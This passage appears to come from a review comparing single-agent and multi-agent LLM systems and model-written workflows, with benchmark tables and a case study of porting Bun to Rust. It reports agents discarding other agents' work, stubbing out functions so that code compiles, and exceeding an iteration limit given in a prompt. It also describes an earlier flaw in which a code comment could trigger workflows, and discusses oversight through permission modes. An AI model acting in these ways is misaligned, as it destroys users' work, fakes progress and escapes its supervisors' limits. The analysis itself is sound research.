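The broadest comparison of fixed designs with a single agent comes from Fu and colleagues. Seven systems, all using GPT-4.1, answered the same 3,302 questions in three separate runs. The questions came from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and instruction following. In five of the systems, people had set the procedure:

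- *CAMEL*: its instructing role and its working role take turns for up to three rounds.
- *AutoGen*: an agent drafts an answer and a critic without tools reviews it, for up to five rounds.
- *LLM-Debate*: two identical agents debate for three rounds, and another model combines their answers.
- *ChatEval*: experts in mathematics, logic and critical thinking speak in turn for two rounds, and a last role extracts the answer.
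- *Jarvis*: a controller splits the request into tasks, creates an executor for each, and joins the results.

The sixth multi-agent system, EvoAgent, rewrites its own prompts. For each question, a model combines and alters three human-written prompts to make more, and the system merges the answers of five of the resulting agents. The model writes the new agents' instructions, but people set the procedure and the number of agents.

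| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,000 | 37,700 |
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,700 | 30,900 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,000 | 137,500 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 33,000 | 44,200 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,700 | 12,500 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,700 | 11,300 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,600 | 17,100 |

Of the five fixed designs, ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and were about two points less accurate, so there is little reason to choose them for a similar mixture of questions. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen were seven to nine points less accurate than the single agent but used only a third to a half as many tokens. Switching from Jarvis to the single agent would use about 205,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, 16 times what Jarvis uses per correct answer.

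Much of the single agent's cost came from HotpotQA, a benchmark on which the systems could use web tools. The single agent used about 78,000 tokens per question on it and scored 63.1%, while Jarvis used 2,700 and scored 64.4%.

EvoAgent beat the single agent by about three points in every run, using 1.27 times as many tokens. But about two thirds of its extra correct answers came from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% and the single agent 78.3%. On the other nine benchmarks together, its lead was only about 1.2 points. The token figure is surprisingly low for a procedure that creates 16 agents per question. Fu and colleagues did not estimate usage where records were missing, so EvoAgent's true token use may be higher.

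No design led on every benchmark. The single agent and EvoAgent each led on three, and LLM-Debate and ChatEval on two each. ChatEval scored 85.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys exact instructions, compared with the single agent's 63.1%. On AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, ChatEval scored 4.4% and the single agent 48.9%. A fixed router that sent each benchmark to its best design would have scored 83.9%, well above any single design. That figure depends on already knowing which design did best on each benchmark, but it suggests that matching the design to the type of question can work better than using one design for everything.

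Fu and colleagues tested their own versions of these systems, rebuilt on shared software. None of the seven lets a lead agent keep adding agents as results come in, so the ten-benchmark test compares ways of organizing work against a single agent and does not cover autonomous teams.

### Correct answers that became wrong

ChatEval scored low in mathematics partly because it replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. In one run on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final output for 371 questions. The first expert answered 350 correctly, but 36 of those answers were wrong in the final output. Only 6 of the 21 wrong answers were corrected, so accuracy fell from 94% to 86%.

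These counts fit the simple model of discussion described earlier, in which a threshold depends on how often agents correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. ChatEval corrected 29% of wrong answers and changed 10% of right answers to wrong ones, which puts the threshold at about 74%. When starting accuracy is above that threshold, ChatEval should lower it. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 21 wrong answers.

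At least one error must have arisen after the experts' discussion, when the system produced its final answer. The question asked how much fruit remained from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges after someone ate 2 pieces. The first and last recorded experts both correctly answered 12, but the final output was 10. A developer could catch this kind of error by having ordinary code compare the final output with the experts' answers.

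### GAIA and the Claude Code result

Fu and colleagues also ran the systems once on GAIA's 165 assistant tasks. They repeated this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and added a run in which Claude Code created agents as it worked.

| System | Solved with GPT-4.1 | Tokens per task with GPT-4.1 | Solved with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | 66.67% | 53,000 | – |
| Jarvis | 46.67% | 332,000 | 26.06% |
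| CAMEL | 39.39% | 469,000 | 25.45% |
| ChatEval | 38.18% | 1,887,000 | 19.39% |
| Single agent | 37.58% | 460,000 | 30.91% |
| LLM-Debate | 36.97% | 415,000 | 17.58% |
| EvoAgent | 36.36% | 1,574,000 | 24.24% |
| AutoGen | 35.76% | 383,000 | 18.79% |

With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent and used 28% fewer tokens, the best result for a fixed procedure in the study. With Qwen3-32B, however, the single agent beat all six multi-agent systems. Jarvis is also only partly fixed. People set its four stages, but a model writes the list of tasks and so determines how many executors there are. That makes it close to a generated workflow, so its lead over the single agent isn't simply a win for plans written by people.

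The Claude Code team scored 20 points more than Jarvis and used less than a sixth of the tokens. This isn't evidence that autonomy helps, because Claude Code is a different harness with its own tools and prompts. It also received tasks in batches, while the other systems took them one at a time, and it could resume interrupted work. Some of its limits are unknown. For these reasons, Fu and colleagues present the run as a separate case study and don't credit the gain to any particular feature.

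The run was not a clear example of autonomy either. Its agents filled four named roles (planner, solver, verifier and writer), and we can't tell from the logs whether people or the model wrote the instructions for those roles.

Two details in the results are reasons for more caution. The Claude Code team scored higher on GAIA's hardest level (69%) than on its easiest (60%), while every other system did much worse on the hardest level. Also, in one published trace, the solver correctly answered a question about a government wildlife database without any recorded search. It may have looked the answer up, since the logs are incomplete, or it may have memorized it, since the answers to these 165 tasks are public.

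Changing the model had about as large an effect as changing the harness. When Fu and colleagues ran the ordinary single agent on GLM-5, a newer model, it solved 65% of the tasks, almost as many as the Claude Code team solved on GPT-4.1.

### A scripted team and a scripted loop

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) varied the arrangement of agents while holding the harness and model constant. The agents had to translate into C++ a Fortran program that predicts the results of particle collisions. The program has hundreds of files, and each translated file had to reproduce the original's numerical results. All 14 runs started with the same code version, written plan and tests.

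In the multi-agent workflow, one agent selected files that didn't depend on each other, several authors translated them in parallel, and an integrator merged and tested the results. The loop had only two agents, an author that worked through the plan and a reviewer that checked the work, and ran for up to five cycles.

| Arrangement | Harness | Model | Files finished, by run | Cost per file, by run |
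|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | Claude Code | Opus 5 | 15 | $2.91 |
| Multi-agent | Claude Code | Sonnet 5, with Opus 5 as integrator | 13, 16 | $2.58, $1.98 |
| Loop | Claude Code | Opus 5 | 15, 13 | $1.18, $1.88 |
| Loop | Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 3 | $1.12 |
| Loop | CodeScribe | Opus 5 | 15, 14, 12 | $1.05, $0.95, $1.07 |
| Loop | CodeScribe | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4, 9, 10 | $1.60, $1.07, $1.01 |
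| Loop | CodeScribe | Sonnet 5 | 3, 3 | $1.94, $2.09 |

The fairest comparison is between a loop and a multi-agent workflow that both used Claude Code and Opus 5 throughout. Each finished 15 files in 69 minutes, and Dhruv and colleagues report that they were the same files. The loop cost $17.76 and the multi-agent workflow $43.68, so the loop cost about 40% as much. The workflow's parallel authoring agents saved no time, and each had to read the same background material, which was long compared with the files they translated.

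The 40% figure may overstate the loop's cost advantage. In notes saved from the first run, Claude Code had told later runs to skip a directory of awkward files, and both runs in the comparison seem to have benefited. When the researchers deleted the notes and ran the loop again, it took on some of those files and cost $1.88 per file, or 65% of the multi-agent figure. They did not rerun the multi-agent workflow without the notes. They had also prompted Claude to write both scripts, but supervised the loop's script closely and the multi-agent script only lightly. More work on the multi-agent script might have made it cheaper to run.

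Both arms were fixed workflows in which a script set the roles and their order, although agents chose which files to translate. The study is therefore evidence against splitting this kind of job among parallel agents, whether a script or an agent plans the split. A lead agent free to choose might have noticed that the files were small and translated them all itself, or it might have started even more author agents.

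CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, enforces limits in code and rejects any tool call that exceeds them. In the Claude Code version of the loop, the same limits were only instructions in a prompt, and one author agent ran for 67 iterations when the limit was 30. No agent in CodeScribe exceeded its limit. With Opus 5, CodeScribe's loop was also cheaper, probably in part because it had tighter control over the use of cheaper stored input. For a supervisor, the difference in compliance matters more than the difference in price.

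### An orchestrator with fixed roles

In August 2026 the consultancy Quesma published a test of a looser design. An orchestrator running Claude Fable 5 planned each task and delegated it to three subagents with fixed roles. Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 reviewed it, and Haiku 4.5 looked things up. People had chosen the roles, but the orchestrator decided what to delegate, how often, and whether to request a review.

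The team attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times. It succeeded in 78% of attempts at a cost of $1,178, ranking seventh on a leaderboard where every other entry used a single model. The leading entry succeeded in 83.8% at roughly half the cost. The team spent about $3.39 per successful attempt, more than twice as much as the leader. These results come from one run with deliberately simple prompts, without a comparison run of the same models under a fixed procedure.

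In this run the orchestrator decided whether to call the reviewer, a choice that a fixed workflow would have taken away from it. It called the reviewer in 76% of attempts, and those succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. Quesma thinks requiring a review could have put first place within reach. That is optimistic, because the orchestrator usually requested a review only once it judged the work finished. Attempts that were going badly often never got that far, and a review would not necessarily have made them succeed.

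Attempts with more handoffs also succeeded less often and cost more. Those with three to five handoffs succeeded 90% of the time at $2.41 each, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time at $9.51 each. Quesma recommends capping the number of handoffs. This would limit spending, but it may not raise the success rate, because many of the long attempts probably ran long because they were already failing.

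Claude's safety filter blocked Opus 5 from attempting three security tasks, such as recovering a password, every time the orchestrator delegated them. As a control, Quesma gave Opus 5 the same tasks directly, and it solved them in all six attempts. The delegated requests may have looked more suspicious without their original context. A fixed workflow that passes on instructions with equally little context could have the same problem.

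### Delegation switched on and off

Other studies compare a lead agent that can create other agents with the same agent when it cannot. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Both runs in each pair used the same model, prompt and time limit. The table gives the share of tasks solved with delegation, then without it.

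| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71% / 71% | 59% / 83% | 59% / 77% |
| RepoZero (translating packages) | 150 | 41% / 40% | 27% / 43% | 39% / 37% |
| NL2Repo (writing a project from a description) | 26 | 58% / 35% | 65% / 58% | 46% / 58% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program) | 50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LoopsBench (long, dependent development work) | 28 | 25% / 21% | 21% / 7% | 25% / 25% |
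| All tasks | 354 | 44% / 41% | 34% / 46% | 38% / 44% |

Delegation significantly lowered the overall success rate of Claude Code and Kimi Code. Codex solved eight more tasks with delegation, which could be due to chance, and used 3.3 times as many tokens. That is about 324 million extra tokens per additional solved task, compared with 7.7 million per solved task without delegation. Delegation worked best on the longest tasks. On LoopsBench, all three agents passed a larger share of the individual tests when they could delegate.

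The agents were also slower with delegation in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. One Kimi Code run shows how the lead agent's planning could be at fault. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, apparently assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before time ran out. The lead agent never assembled or tested the whole program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. A developer who knew the time limit could have prevented this with a rule that stops the subagents ten minutes before the end.

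The three products give their lead agents different kinds of freedom. Codex starts subagents one at a time as it works, Claude Code writes a script that starts them, and Kimi Code starts a batch built from a template. Codex has the most freedom to adjust its plan and was the only one that didn't lose overall. But the agents also ran on different models, so Li and colleagues' results can't show whether that freedom helped.

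A lead agent may also decline to delegate. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on a task scored by the income a model-serving system would earn per hour of GPU time. Neither agent started any subagents when they were optional. When the researchers required at least five, the agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent about 28% of its tool calls on coordination and completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The agent running on Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave those running experiments their own GPUs. *Singularity-Bench* concludes that how an agent divides the work matters more than whether it is required to.

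Some models delegate much more than others, without an obvious benefit. On the tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started an average of 4.9 subagents per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely started any. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower in the harness where the researchers counted subagents than in a second harness. Only Grok 4.5 scored significantly higher in the first harness, and it delegated less often than Fable 5. Some delegation seems to reflect a model's general tendency rather than the needs of the task, which is a reason for developers to set their own cap on subagents.

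### A plan made before or during the run

The closest test of fixed against run-time planning is a small experiment in *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a run as a graph in which a link joins two steps if the later one needs the earlier one. A *bridge edge* is a link whose removal splits the graph in two. In the investor's report, the research on company nine may need only the company's name and the list of questions from the rest of the job, so a single link joins it to the rest. Yuan and colleagues argue that work should be handed to a subagent at bridge edges, because little information has to pass across them.

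Yuan and colleagues' system, SAIGE, predicts bridge edges as it works and starts a subagent at each. For comparison, they built a version that draws the whole graph before the work begins and then keeps to it. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and were limited to four agents by default. The benchmarks were Deep Research Bench II, which scores research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks.

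| System | Research reports: score | Input tokens | Everyday tasks: score | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.49 | 2,805 million | 53.57 | 189 million |
| Graph fixed before the run | 54.98 | 2,919 million | 68.93 | 195 million |
| Graph built during the run | 55.23 | 2,745 million | 71.80 | 185 million |

The fixed graph achieved about 93% of the flexible version's gain over a single agent on research reports (3.49 of 3.74 points) and 84% on everyday tasks (15.36 of 18.23). Changing the maximum number of agents from two to six made little difference to the comparison on research reports, where each version was sometimes ahead. On everyday tasks, the fixed graph did better with two agents, but the flexible version led by about two to three points when three or more were allowed. Yuan and colleagues explain that everyday tasks vary more in structure, so a plan made in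 advance is more often wrong.

This suggests that most of the benefit of dividing such work doesn't depend on being able to change the plan partway through. But this was one experiment on one model, using a system its designers were promoting, and the results were reported without error ranges. The fixed graph was also created anew for each task, apparently by the model, so the experiment tests when a model should plan. A single procedure written by people and reused for every task might do worse than either version.

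### The test that is missing

To settle the question, researchers would have to test a fixed and an autonomous system with the same lead model, subagents, tools and token budget. People would set the number of subagents and the task of each in the fixed system, while the lead agent would decide both during the run in the autonomous one. No published test seems to do this across a range of tasks. Fu and colleagues list a similar comparison as future work, between no subagents, a fixed number, and a number the model chooses. Cao and colleagues came close when they tested a fixed team of four on GPU kernels, but they covered only one task and reported the result inconsistently.

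The choice of tasks could determine which system does better, so a useful test would include both tasks whose parts are known in advance and tasks whose parts become clear only during the work, and report the results separately. It would also have to give both systems the same amount of prompt tuning.

A third arm could reuse, unchanged, a plan the lead agent wrote for an earlier request of the same kind. If the reused plan did as well as a new one, developers could have a model write the plan once, have a person check it, and then run it as a fixed workflow.

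## Workflows that a model writes for each task

Generated workflows, in which a model writes the plan and software then runs it, are already on sale. Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code as a research preview in May 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Dynamic Workflows for Parallel Agent Coordination*. They are now generally available. Claude writes each workflow as a JavaScript program.

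Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains the reasons for this design. An agent that plans and works in one context may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own findings when it checks them, and it gradually loses track of its instructions as the harness summarizes older material. A loop in code goes through all 50 items because it keeps count, and the script can assign the checking to an agent that didn't do the work.

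The engineers also argue that fixed workflows are usually generic because they have to handle every edge case, whereas Claude can now write a workflow for the task at hand. They give no measurements to support either argument.

### From request to answer

A user can ask for a workflow in ordinary words or with the keyword "ultracode". When the setting of the same name is on, Claude decides when to write a workflow, and it may write several for a single request, such as one to understand some code, one to change it and one to verify the change.

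Suppose the investor asks which small firms threaten a market leader, so that nobody knows at the start how many firms there are. In simplified form, the script might be:

```
firms = agent("List small firms that compete with the market leader")

findings = for each firm in firms, in parallel:
    facts   = agent("Find its products, revenue and managers", firm)
    verdict = agent("Try to prove these facts wrong", facts)
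    if verdict is "refuted":
        facts = agent("Research the firm again", firm, verdict)
    return facts

return agent("Write a report comparing the firms", findings)
```

Each call to `agent` starts one subagent. Before the run, Claude Code normally shows the user the planned phases, and the user can read the script, approve it or cancel. The script then runs in the background. It can't open files or run commands itself, so the subagents do that. The user can watch each subagent's tool calls and token use, and can stop the run, but can't give the script new instructions partway through. Anthropic advises users who want to approve each stage to make each one a separate workflow.

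The subagents' findings stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context. When Claude delegates turn by turn, every subagent's result enters that context, which limits how many subagents Claude can manage.

The script also determines how much checking takes place. Claude Code's built-in research workflow searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources and has agents vote on each claim. It leaves out claims that fail the check and lists those it couldn't check as unverified.

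A badly written script can hide a subagent's failure. If a subagent fails during parallel work, the run usually continues with an empty result in its place. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation, which audits files for missing login checks, discards empty results before returning the rest. If a subagent failed, the file it was auditing would therefore be missing from the results, and the script would give no warning. Someone who reads the script beforehand could notice this and ask Claude to report failures.

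### Limits on the number of agents

| Limit | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 16, fewer on a small machine | Enforced, but users can set it from 1 to 256 |
| Agents in one run | 1,000 | Enforced |
| Items in one parallel list | 4,096 | The software rejects a longer list |
| Size guideline | Fewer than 10 agents, or fewer than 5 on the Pro plan | Advice to Claude when it writes the script |
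| Size warning | More than 25 agents or 1.5 million projected tokens | Tells the user, but doesn't stop the run |

The investor's script would need between 62 and 92 agents for 30 firms, depending on how many findings the checkers refute, which is well above the default guideline. If the first agent listed 400 firms, the script would need between 802 and 1,202 agents and could reach the enforced limit before writing the report.

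Since June 2026, Claude Code's ordinary subagents have been able to start other agents, up to five levels deep. Boris Cherny, who released that change, called the five-level cap a starting point, according to claudefa.st, a third-party guide. Anthropic's documentation for workflows doesn't specify whether agents started by a script can do the same, or whether the agents they start would count towards the 1,000-agent limit.

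Administrators can turn workflows off for a whole organization, but runs already in progress continue. They can also restrict which models the agents use. They can't disable the ultracode setting by itself, and that setting removes both the size warning and the limit on how many subagents Claude can run at once outside workflows.

### The port of Bun

The best-documented use of dynamic workflows is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Bun often had small memory leaks and occasionally crashed, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which sells the tool and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

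| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Original program | 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments |
| Time until the new version was merged | 11 days |
| Workflows | About 50 |
| Agents at the busiest time | About 64 |
| Tests on Linux | 60,624, all passed |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. A workflow then examined every data field in the program to determine how long its memory had to remain available. Before translating all 1,448 files, he tried the procedure on three.

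In most of the later workflows, one agent wrote code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. According to Sumner, each reviewer saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. Cognition had also found that its reviewer worked best without the coding agent's context. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the new code released memory that another component still needed, an error the compiler had not detected.

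The translated program didn't compile at first. After Sumner reorganized its modules, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and workflows divided these among the agents. Other workflows ran the tests and repaired failures. Within two days of the first full automated test run, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By the merge, all tests passed on every platform, and Sumner checked that none had been skipped. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives a slightly lower pass rate, 99.8%.

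Bun suited this method unusually well because its existing tests checked the program's behavior and didn't depend on the language it was written in, so the same tests could be run on the old and new versions. Agents could read the original code to see what their translations should do, work through the compiler's list of errors, and use the tests to tell when the work was nearly finished. The investor's report has no equivalent of these. A checker may catch a wrong revenue figure, but no test suite can establish that the report covers every important competitor.

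Even a suite this large missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all since fixed. In one, a line that updated some data sat inside a check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so developers' test builds worked but the released version didn't. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code has itself run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

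### How much of the plan Claude made

For most of the eleven days, Sumner watched the workflows, read their output, and had Claude change the scripts when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's uncommitted work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced some difficult functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewers to reject long comments justifying such workarounds.

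Sumner also decided to translate everything at once, chose the order of the main stages and specified separate reviewers. Claude wrote the scripts, but Sumner, who had built the original program, did much of the planning. The port is good evidence that generated scripts can coordinate many agents over several days under close supervision, but weaker evidence that a model could plan such a project by itself.

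The port also had no comparison run using a single agent, a lead agent delegating turn by turn, or a human-written script, so the result can't show how much the generated workflows contributed. The model, the tests and Sumner's knowledge of Bun may have mattered more.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port. At $165,000, that is $55,000 for each year of engineering work replaced, well below what an experienced engineer normally costs. The $165,000 leaves out his own time, the machines and the work done after the merge. Sumner also says the team would never have attempted the port without Claude. The practical alternative was to keep fixing Bun's bugs one at a time, and he gives no cost for that.

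### What a workflow costs

Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows can use "substantially more tokens" than an ordinary Claude Code session but doesn't say how many more. It recommends starting with a small part of the job, such as one directory, to estimate the cost of the whole. Users can also set a token budget in the prompt. *A harness for every task* advises against workflows for most ordinary coding, which doesn't need a panel of five reviewers.

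Sharing stored input reduces the cost per token. Agents with the same model, tools and settings begin with the same instructions, so Claude Code delays most of the agents in a batch for up to five seconds while the first agent's request stores those instructions for the others. In the Bun port, the agents read 72 billion tokens of stored input and 5.9 billion tokens of new input, so about 92% of the input was billed at the lower rate for stored text.

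There is little independent evidence on cost. The blog post *You can't save on overhead you weren't paying* reports that a task cost about twice as much with a workflow as with Anchor, the blogger's own multi-agent method. The blogger acknowledges the conflict of interest, and the result of a single comparison may not hold for other tasks.

Li and colleagues tested far more tasks and found that delegating by script lowered Claude Code's success rate. Many of the tasks were ordinary repairs with a time limit, and Anthropic now advises against using a workflow for that kind of work. The test therefore doesn't show how workflows perform on very large jobs. The Claude Code team that scored well on GAIA in Fu and colleagues' study used a different arrangement with four named roles, so its score isn't evidence about this feature either.

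### A new plan for each question

A workflow written for a single request can fit it closely, but may perform no better than a good general-purpose one. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on short questions by comparing AFlow, which finds one workflow for a whole benchmark, with ScoreFlow, which trains a model to write a new workflow for each question. Qwen-Plus carried out the steps in both cases.

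| Benchmark | One workflow: accuracy | Tokens | New workflow per question: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.3% | 14.0 million | 91.5% | 20.6 million |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 77.6% | 31.1 million | 76.9% | 27.2 million |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.6% | 11.1 million | 97.8% | 28.3 million |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 82.9% | 30.6 million | 84.4% | 40.3 million |
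| HumanEval (programming) | 99.2% | 5.3 million | 98.9% | 3.9 million |
| MBPP (programming) | 89.7% | 3.9 million | 89.6% | 3.9 million |

Compared with using a single workflow, writing a new one for each question raised average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and used 29% more tokens in total. The gain was largest on MATH, at 1.4 points. The single workflow did slightly better on three benchmarks.

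The token figures include the tokens used to find or train the workflows and, for ScoreFlow, to write one for each test question. They exclude the tokens used to run the workflows on the test questions. They also combine tokens used once with tokens used for every question, so a developer can't work out from them after how many questions one method would use fewer tokens than another.

Wang and colleagues also base an argument on what they call coverage. They ran AFlow's five best workflows on each question and counted it as covered if any of the five answered correctly. On MATH, the five covered 87.0% of the questions, more than ScoreFlow's 84.4% accuracy. But this gives AFlow five chances and ScoreFlow one, and a user would still have to know which of the five answers was right.

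The same data suggest that a small collection of workflows could be useful. Running AFlow's best workflow five times covered only 83.4% of the MATH questions, so most of the extra coverage came from different workflows rather than from luck. A router that predicted which workflow suited each question might provide some of that gain without writing a new plan each time.

These benchmarks favor a single plan because their questions are similar. Requests to Claude Code vary much more, and a script for translating a program would be useless for researching competitors. The study is therefore more relevant to an investor who wants the same kind of report every month than to one who asks for something different each time.

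### Whether a model can tell a good plan from a bad one

Wang and colleagues also wanted to make AFlow's search cheaper. Their method, SCALE, has the model that writes the workflows predict how well each will score, then runs it on 1% to 3% of the usual validation questions. It estimates the full score as

(1 − α) × prediction + α × score on the small sample,

where α is zero if the two numbers roughly agree and rises, up to a limit, as they move apart. Compared with AFlow, SCALE cut token use by 54% to 83%, depending on the benchmark, and lowered average accuracy by 0.61 points.

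The model's predictions alone had a correlation of 0.05 with the scores from full testing, so they gave almost no indication of which workflow was better. The correlation for the small samples was 0.68. The predictions came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a 2026 frontier model would probably judge plans better. Still, the result is a reason to try a generated script on a few items before running it on hundreds, as Sumner did with three files.

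Writing the plan for a script like the investor's probably costs very little compared with running dozens of agents. The larger risk is that nobody has tested the plan. A user who is satisfied with a run can save its script as a command and reuse it with new input for similar requests.

### What people can still control

A generated workflow gives a supervisor a plan to read before the work begins, provided that the software stops to show it. This depends on Claude Code's permission mode:

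| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks for approval |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | Before every run of a newly written script |
| Auto | Before the first workflow only, or never if ultracode is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Runs started by other software | Never, but the session's permission rules still apply |

Anthropic recommends auto mode for dynamic workflows, so a user who follows its advice will usually see an approval request only once. After that, the user can still read the plan, but the run doesn't wait for them to do so. A more serious gap in earlier versions allowed an outsider to start a workflow by writing "ultracode" in a comment on a proposed code change, if the comment reached the conversation. Claude Code now requires the user to type the keyword.

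A reader of the script can see each agent's task and the order of the tasks, but each agent still chooses its own steps. For example, the commands that discarded other agents' work in the Bun port were not in Sumner's script. To control such actions, developers need permission rules, which apply to a workflow's agents as they do to other subagents. In auto mode, a separate classifier also reviews the agents' actions. It doesn't treat the script's instructions as requests from the user, so Claude can't authorize an action by writing it into the script.

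The model now writes the plan, although people can edit it. People also no longer set the number of agents, because a script can start one for every item it discovers, and the size guideline is only advice. Agents in a workflow normally pass their results through the script, which makes their communication easier to supervise than in a team whose members message one another.

Saving a script restores some of this control. A person can review it once, limit the length of the list and share it with colleagues, who then run the same steps each time. The script is then in effect a fixed workflow that a model drafted. Claude Code also prevents scripts from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that resuming an interrupted run repeats the same calls.

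## Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Developers have replaced many of the models tested so far, and people disagree about how newer models affect the gap between one agent and a team. Some expect it to shrink. Developers built teams partly to make up for a single model's weaknesses, such as a limited context window and a tendency to miss its own mistakes, and stronger models suffer less from both. If Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold is roughly right, each new model also pushes more tasks above it.

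The other expectation is that teams of agents will become more useful, because developers have begun training models to divide work and direct subagents. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, argues on the Kimi website that the bottleneck is now the "single-agent, sequential execution model itself".

Both expectations could be right. A stronger model may not need a team for the tasks of 2023 and may still direct a team well on tasks that were too hard for models then. Results on a benchmark that stays the same tend to support the first expectation, because its tasks get easier for a single agent with every new model.

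### Older team designs on a newer model

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three multi-agent systems on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The systems' designers had reported large gains with ChatGPT, an older model. People had set the agents' roles in all three systems, so the results compare fixed teams with a single agent and don't cover autonomous teams. "Errors removed" is the team's gain as a share of the single agent's errors.

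| System and benchmark | ChatGPT: one agent / team | Errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent / team | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval | 67.0% / 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% / 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP | 52.2% / 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% / 80.8% | 6% |
| Debate on GSM8K | 77% / 85% | 35% | 93.8% / 94.6% | 13% |

The gains of teams over single agents fell from between 8 and 21 percentage points to between 0.8 and 3. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because a team can add at most 6.2 points when a single agent already scores 93.8%. However, the share of the single agent's errors that the team removed, a measure that accounts for this limit, also fell by more than half on every benchmark.

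The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The ChatGPT figures come from the papers that introduced the three systems, and designers have reason to publish the tests on which their system does well. The benchmarks had also been public for years, so Gemini may have been trained on some of the answers. That would raise the single agent's score and leave the team less room to improve on it.

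A more direct comparison in the same paper doesn't show the gain shrinking. Gao, Li and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash and checked which questions each system answered correctly. The single agent and the team had the same result on about 80% of questions. With the stronger model, both answered more questions correctly, but the number that only the team got right hardly changed, and neither did the number that only the single agent got right. The team's net gain is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have changed much either.

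The difference in token use is clearer. On GSM8K, the debating agents wrote about 2,740 tokens per question and the single agent about 215. If these counts come from the same runs as the scores, each additional correct answer took about 316,000 output tokens, compared with 229 per correct answer for the single agent. On AIME, the hardest mathematics problems in the study, the team consistently scored higher than the single agent, but it read 220 times as many tokens and wrote 11 times as many.

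Gao, Li and colleagues recommend combining single agents with multi-agent teams, either by sending each request to the system that suits it or by trying one system before the other. They report that this raised accuracy by 1.1% to 12%. The cost saving is uncertain, because they report it as up to 20% in one place and up to 88.1% in another. With either method, the team still has some use as single agents improve, but users pay for it less often.

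*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and also finds that the gains from teams shrink as models get stronger. Like Gao, Li and colleagues' results, this finding is mostly about teams that people designed.

### One agent and several on BrowseComp

Developers have published scores for newer models with and without subagents, mostly on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which describe the company's tests of each model. The Kimi figures come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). The last column compares each team of agents with the best single agent that used the same model.

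| Model | Arrangement | Accuracy | Token limits | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | One agent | 60.6% | 256,000-token context | – |
| | One agent that clears old material from its context | 74.9% | – | – |
| | Lead agent with subagents | 78.4% | – | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | One agent | 83.73% | 10 million | – |
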